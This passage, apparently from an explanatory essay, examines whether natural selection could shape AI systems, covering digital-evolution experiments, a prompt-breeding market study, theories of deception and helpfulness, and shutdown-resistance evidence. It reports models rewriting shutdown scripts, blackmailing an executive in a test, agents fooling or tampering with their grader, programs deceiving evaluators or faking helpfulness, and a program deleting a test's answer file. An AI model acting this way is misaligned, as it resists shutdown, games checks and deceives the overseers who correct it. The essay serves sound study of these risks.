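Preventing regrowth can therefore make an imperfect purge work. The argument also fails if the purge is complete, or if no resistant variant exists and mutation doesn't produce one in time. In a population of a million, there would be one resistant program at the start, and the first purge would have a 90% chance of destroying it.

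Resistance may also slow a program's copying. To recover from a purge, the ordinary programs in this example have to multiply about a hundredfold. If the resistant ones copied themselves at half the rate, they would multiply only tenfold in the same time, which would cancel the advantage they had gained from resistance. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are therefore right about the direction of selection, but "bound to" is too strong.

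A purge also has to cover the whole population, which may extend beyond the machines being purged. Ray's team worried that organisms would evolve to ignore the network and copy themselves only locally, so they added a routine called the Apocalypse, which killed every organism on one machine at regular intervals. Organisms from other machines then moved in. Of the lineages on the purged machine, only those that had sent copies elsewhere survived, so the routine selected for spreading. An administrator who wiped infected computers one at a time could unintentionally select for spreading too.

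### How arms races end

Boudry expects an arms race with feral AI that neither side finally wins. He points out that defenders have always caught up with a new virus long before it infected every computer. He thinks feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved so quickly that it won before anyone could respond, which he finds very implausible.

*Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession* (Smith, 2014) compares 25 years of malware to the way one community of plants replaces another on the same ground. As computers changed and antivirus software improved, new types of malware replaced old ones, and neither malware nor antivirus software won for good.

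However, people wrote both the malware and the defences, so both sides improved about as fast as people can program. The record contains no attackers that could redesign themselves faster than defenders could study them, so it is weak evidence about the situation that would worry Boudry's opponents most.

One side of an arms race can also drive the other extinct, as hyperparasites did to parasites in Tierra. Boudry observes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. This is partly because parasites need their hosts, but selection doesn't protect hosts just because parasites will need them later. Feral software would likewise need people to supply electricity and working computers. That dependence might restrain the software while it lasted, but it wouldn't prevent a great deal of damage short of human extinction.

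One side seldom wins completely, which is some reassurance about the worst outcome, but a continuing conflict can still do harm. For example, antibiotic resistance hasn't ended medicine, but people still die of infections that used to be curable.

Confinement gives people an advantage they lack in an open arms race, because the owner of a single virtual machine can kill every organism in it by switching it off. This works only while the owner knows where every copy is and is willing to lose them all. A permanent reserve on thousands of volunteers' computers would have made both conditions harder to meet.

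## Whether today's AI systems are under the same selection

Nobody designed commercial language models to evolve, so it isn't obvious that the behaviour of Tierra's or Avida's organisms tells us anything about them. The risk assessment that Rana and Singh propose would look for five properties of a working evolutionary loop:

1. Replication: the system can create new instances by itself.
2. Heritable persistence: instructions, memories, tools or code carry over into later versions.
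3. Variation: something changes what carries over, such as further training, merging or self-modification.
4. Selection pressure: rewards, benchmarks, sales, users' attention or success at evading control affect which versions continue.
5. Access to the environment: the system can act through browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures.

The last column of this table describes the Darwin Gödel Machine.

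| | Tierra | Commercial model series | Agents that rewrite their own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication | Organisms copy themselves | The company makes and runs the copies | A control program creates each new agent |
| Heritable persistence | The whole genome | Designs, data and sometimes weights | The code around a fixed language model |
| Variation | Random errors | Mostly deliberate changes | Changes that the agents propose |
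| Selection pressure | Competition for memory and processor time | Benchmarks, sales and developers' tests | Benchmark scores |
| Access to the environment | Almost none | Often broad | Tools for editing and running code |

A system that could replicate like Tierra's organisms and had the access of a commercial AI model would worry both sides of the debate. Some AI models have already copied themselves in tests.

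The properties also have to belong to the same thing. A chatbot's memory may persist for years and change every day, but it doesn't evolve by natural selection unless successful memories get copied into other chatbots.

Rana and Singh's fourth property is too broad to separate breeding from blind selection, because it includes both sales and evasion. The distinction therefore depends almost entirely on replication. Their thresholds are mostly rules, such as a ban on systems that deploy themselves without supervision. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep records of each system's lineage. They don't give a level at which a partly evolvable system becomes too evolvable.

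### A market that breeds instructions

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, created an evolutionary loop from language-model agents and a few rules about money. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. In each round, every agent received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The agents all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model with each task.

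Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers set up two markets:

- In the accuracy market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, and agents could write as much as they liked for free.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token they wrote. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. To replace it, the computer picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The new agent started with 1,000 units and inherited only the rewritten prompt. The agents had no memory, got no feedback, and weren't told about the payments or the bankruptcies. Claude didn't know about the market either when it rewrote the prompts, so nothing in the system could have planned for success.

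Claude might tend to make prompts longer or more careful whenever it rewrites them, which could look like selection. To check this, Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition without money. Each round, the computer removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
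|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The two markets were about equally harsh at first. An average agent lost 0.63 × 500 − 100 = 215 units a round in the accuracy market and 309 − 100 = 209 in the token market. The markets then produced almost opposite populations. Prompts in the accuracy market came to include advice such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market included "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten token-market runs, but never in the neutral condition, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

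Accuracy rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, about half as much as the 57 points it rose in the accuracy market. With only ten runs, the neutral rise could be chance, but Claude may also tend to write more careful prompts. Accuracy still ended significantly higher in the accuracy market, even though that market replaced fewer agents per round and so gave any such tendency less opportunity to build up. The difference in tokens between these two conditions could be chance. The evidence is clearer in the token market, where selection moved both traits in the opposite direction from the neutral condition.

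Selection in the token market favored short answers, and agents that wrote less had usually done less of the working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. It was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the language model rather than from selection. In terms of the Price equation, accuracy fell because it covaried negatively with fitness, although it had no direct effect on fitness.

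Pilgrim and colleagues say that the result resembles selfishness in Hendrycks's sense, since agents prospered by giving cheap and useless answers, but that no agent was pursuing its own interest. A bad measure seems to be enough to explain it, since an engineer who simply kept the cheapest prompt would probably also have ended up with a silent agent that guessed. This is a conflict over purpose in a breeder scenario, with a very careless breeder. (The researchers themselves compare their design to an evolutionary algorithm with an economic fitness function.)

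By the end, agents in the accuracy market wrote 283 more tokens per answer than agents in the token market and were right 84 percentage points more often. Real customers sometimes notice wrong answers. If people charged for tokens and also fined wrong answers, the accurate agents would do better when the fine was more than 283/0.84, or about 337, times the charge per token. If customers noticed only one wrong answer in ten, the fine would have to be more than about 3,370 times that charge. The danger is therefore greatest where people pay for AI by the token and rarely check its work.

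The experiment used one language model and one kind of task, and the agents couldn't trade or communicate. Pilgrim and colleagues also adjusted some settings in a pilot study, including the instruction for rewriting prompts. The result demonstrates that such evolution can happen, as they say, but it doesn't show how strongly real markets select among prompts.

### When AI systems design their successors

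Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers programs that design the next generation. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power people give its descendants. Harris imagines a tree of programs that branches forever and never produces the same program twice, whereas mutation in DNA is roughly reversible, so a biological population can return to earlier genomes.

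Fitness needn't increase in such a tree. The basic assumptions allow each program to design a slightly worse successor, indefinitely. A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descent multiplies per generation. The average is geometric because growth compounds. Suppose lineage A multiplies by 4 and 0.5 in alternate generations, while lineage B always multiplies by 1.5. After one generation, A is ahead by 4 to 1.5. After ten, A has grown 32-fold and B about 58-fold, and B will eventually make up almost the whole population.

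With two further assumptions, Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable value. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which is equally fit and only ever copies itself. The locked copies preserve a good design even if its other descendants turn out badly. Developers do something similar when they keep an old version of a model available.

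High fitness benefits people only if the fittest programs are also useful. Harris shows that if a program's expected usefulness depends smoothly on its fitness, average usefulness settles at the level expected of the fittest programs. But this result doesn't hold if a single bad program can do unlimited harm, since even a tiny remaining share of bad programs could then cause a catastrophe.

Harris also considers what happens when programs can gain computing power by deceiving the people who evaluate them:

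fitness = contribution from capability + contribution from deception

Suppose capability can add up to 10 points to a program's fitness and deception up to 1. A program can reach the maximum of 11 only by being as capable and as deceptive as possible, so the population moves towards both, even though deception adds little.

This result assumes that programs inherit capability and deception independently and that neither interferes with the other. It does show that a small reward for deception is enough for deception to spread unless something offsets it, such as developers refusing to run the descendants of programs they catch deceiving.

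Harris suggests basing fitness on automatic tests rather than human judgment, because programs would then gain nothing from deceiving people. He acknowledges that they could still exploit the tests, as one of GenProg's programs did by deleting the file of correct answers.

This theory describes a breeder scenario because people control the computing power throughout. It does not cover programs that obtain computing power by themselves, communicate with each other, or borrow from unrelated programs.

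### When helping people leaves more copies

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, study AI systems that reproduce with less human control but may need people to restore them after a failure. In each AI generation (one cycle of training and deployment), an instance either helps people or devotes itself entirely to its own replication. They call helpful behaviour "aligned" but assume nothing about what the system wants.

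Helping uses up resources, so in normal times lineages that help grow more slowly. Occasionally, though, a shock such as an infrastructure failure affects every instance in a lineage at once. If people prefer to restore instances that helped them, helping works like insurance. When restoration is all that people offer, the share of helpful behaviour that maximises a lineage's long-run growth is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

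where

- p is the chance of a shock in each generation;
- c is the share of an instance's resources that helping uses up;
- s is the chance that people restore a helpful instance, while an unhelpful one has a chance of 1 − s;
- r is 2s − 1, the difference between those two chances;
- h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, divided by people's ability to restore it.

Selection favours never helping if the formula gives a negative number, and always helping if it gives more than 1.

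Suppose shocks come once in 50 generations and helping uses up 10% of an instance's resources. With perfect targeting (s = 100%) and no ability to restore itself, the best lineage helps p/c = 20% of the time. This lowers its growth in normal generations by only 2%, whereas a lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock. If s falls to 95%, the best lineage helps about 15% of the time. If it can also restore itself a tenth as well as people can, this falls to about 4%. If s is below about 86%, selection favours never helping, even when the lineage depends completely on people for repairs.

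AI systems' dependence on people protects people only if they can tell which systems help them and act on that knowledge. If people restore every lineage equally, a lineage that helps them uses resources to produce a benefit that its rivals share. The argument from reciprocity is naturally read as saying that AI systems will treat people well as long as the systems depend on them, but dependence alone is not enough.

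People can also reward helpful systems in normal times. If B is the reward as a share of an instance's normal output, Lo and Zhao find that selection favours helping all the time when

r × B ≥ c

They compare this to Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of targeting replacing relatedness as r. If people reward the right instances 80% of the time, r is 0.6, so a reward of about 17% is enough to offset a cost of 10%. This seems to fit commercial AI better than the insurance argument does, because customers and companies choose between models all the time, without waiting for a disaster. It is also close to what Boudry and Friederich mean by domestication.

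Several things can weaken these incentives. A lineage might do better by repairing itself than by earning help. As the AI population grows, people may be unable to provide enough restoration for all of it. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort, and people who skip it may still benefit. Lo and Zhao treat careful checking as an inherited trait, so natural selection among people can eliminate it. This is the least realistic part of their theory, since a company or government can change its policy long before another human generation grows up.

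Even if selection favours some helping, it may be too little for people to survive alongside a growing AI population. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values, assuming that AI systems couldn't restore themselves and that people offered no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured enough helping in only 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% raised this to 36.4%. They warn that these figures aren't forecasts, because nobody knows which values are realistic. Still, regular rewards seem likely to be much more reliable than gratitude after a disaster.

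Punishment can also work, but it can be too severe. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping people's control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge one system in ten, and they penalise any system they judge selfish by reducing its number of copies. Genuine helpers do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Openly selfish systems do better than helpers under a weaker penalty, and systems that fake helpfulness do better under a stronger one, because evaluators sometimes punish genuine helpers by mistake but never catch the fakes. If evaluators never mistook genuine helpers for selfish systems, the penalty would have no upper limit in this example.

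Lo and Zhao assume that instances of the same lineage choose independently, so some can help while others replicate. Copies of one commercial model may behave much more alike. If they all make the same choice, a mixed strategy doesn't spread the lineage's risk, and selection favours either complete helpfulness or complete selfishness. Without rewards in normal times, complete helpfulness then requires greater dependence on people than a mixed strategy would.

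### Why a language model might resist shutdown

None of these theories is needed to explain the best-known cases of apparent self-preservation, which researchers observed in language models that had never competed to stay switched on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews the evidence, including a test in which Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. According to Chin, OpenAI's model o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown.

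Chin attributes this to instrumental convergence. The model stays on because it can't finish its task otherwise, and it needn't value its own existence. Palisade has suggested that training may contribute, because developers often reward models for reaching the right final answer in mathematics and coding. A model may then learn to get around obstacles to that answer, including a shutdown script.

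The large effect of a single instruction fits this account, since the instruction changes what counts as doing the task properly. Lo and Zhao mention an incident that also fits, in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. That would help them get a good grade but has no obvious connection with staying switched on.

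But Palisade also found that models resisted more when it told them they would never run again. A shutdown leaves the assigned problems unfinished whether or not it is permanent, so the task alone doesn't explain the difference.

Imitation of human writing might explain why AI systems resist a permanent shutdown more than a temporary one, as Boudry argues it explains apparent deception. Human writing includes many people who fear death and quite a few fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. A permanent shutdown is more like death, so it may prompt more of the behaviour those texts associate with death.

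Some evidence for this comes from a test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Models in a simulated company learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and some threatened to reveal the affair. Chin reports that Anthropic later reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and fictional stories about well-behaved AI. This suggests that training text affects whether a model protects itself, although the principles may have had more effect than the stories.

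Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for self-preservation in a simpler setting. They put language-model agents in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic artificial world in which agents gather sugar, consume it to stay alive, and die when they run out. The simulation puts the agents' survival at stake without an office plot that a model might associate with thrillers.

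But it doesn't remove the influence of human text. An agent that hoards food could be imitating people in a famine, or it could assume it is playing a game where the goal is to stay alive. Tierra's organisms had no such background, so any behaviour their ancestor lacked had to evolve during the run. A language-model agent can act to save itself in the first round, before selection in the simulated world has had any effect. Survival behaviour in such a world is therefore evidence of evolved self-interest only if it becomes more common over generations because it gets agents copied.

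### Telling the explanations apart

A version of the market experiment could test this. Suppose agents are sometimes instructed to shut down, and those that ignore the instruction keep earning and leave more copies. In a neutral population, the computer would choose at random which agents to copy. If the share of agents ignoring the instruction rose from 5% to 50% under selection but stayed near 5% in the neutral population, selection would explain the rise. Imitation or attachment to a task could still explain the original 5%.

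Two other changes would help to identify what an agent is protecting:

| | Imitation of human text | Means to a task | Evolved self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated system will finish the task equally well | Resistance continues | Resistance disappears | Resistance continues |
| Shutting down one agent lets many of its copies run | Resistance may continue, as if the agent feared death | Depends on whether the copies will do the task | Resistance tends to disappear |

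The prediction about copies follows from Hamilton's rule. Two copies of a program have a relatedness of 1, so selection favours giving up one to save two, if such situations have affected which programs left copies. A person who fears death would hardly be reassured to learn that two identical people will replace them. An agent that resisted shutdown even when shutting down would preserve more copies of itself would therefore look more like an imitation of a person than a product of natural selection.

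These tests work best on agents whose history researchers know. A commercial model could combine all three influences, since developers train it on human text, reward it for completing tasks, and then choose which versions to keep. If imitating human text makes a few versions resist shutdown, and resisting helps those versions get copied, selection can spread a behaviour that Tierra's organisms would have had to evolve from scratch.
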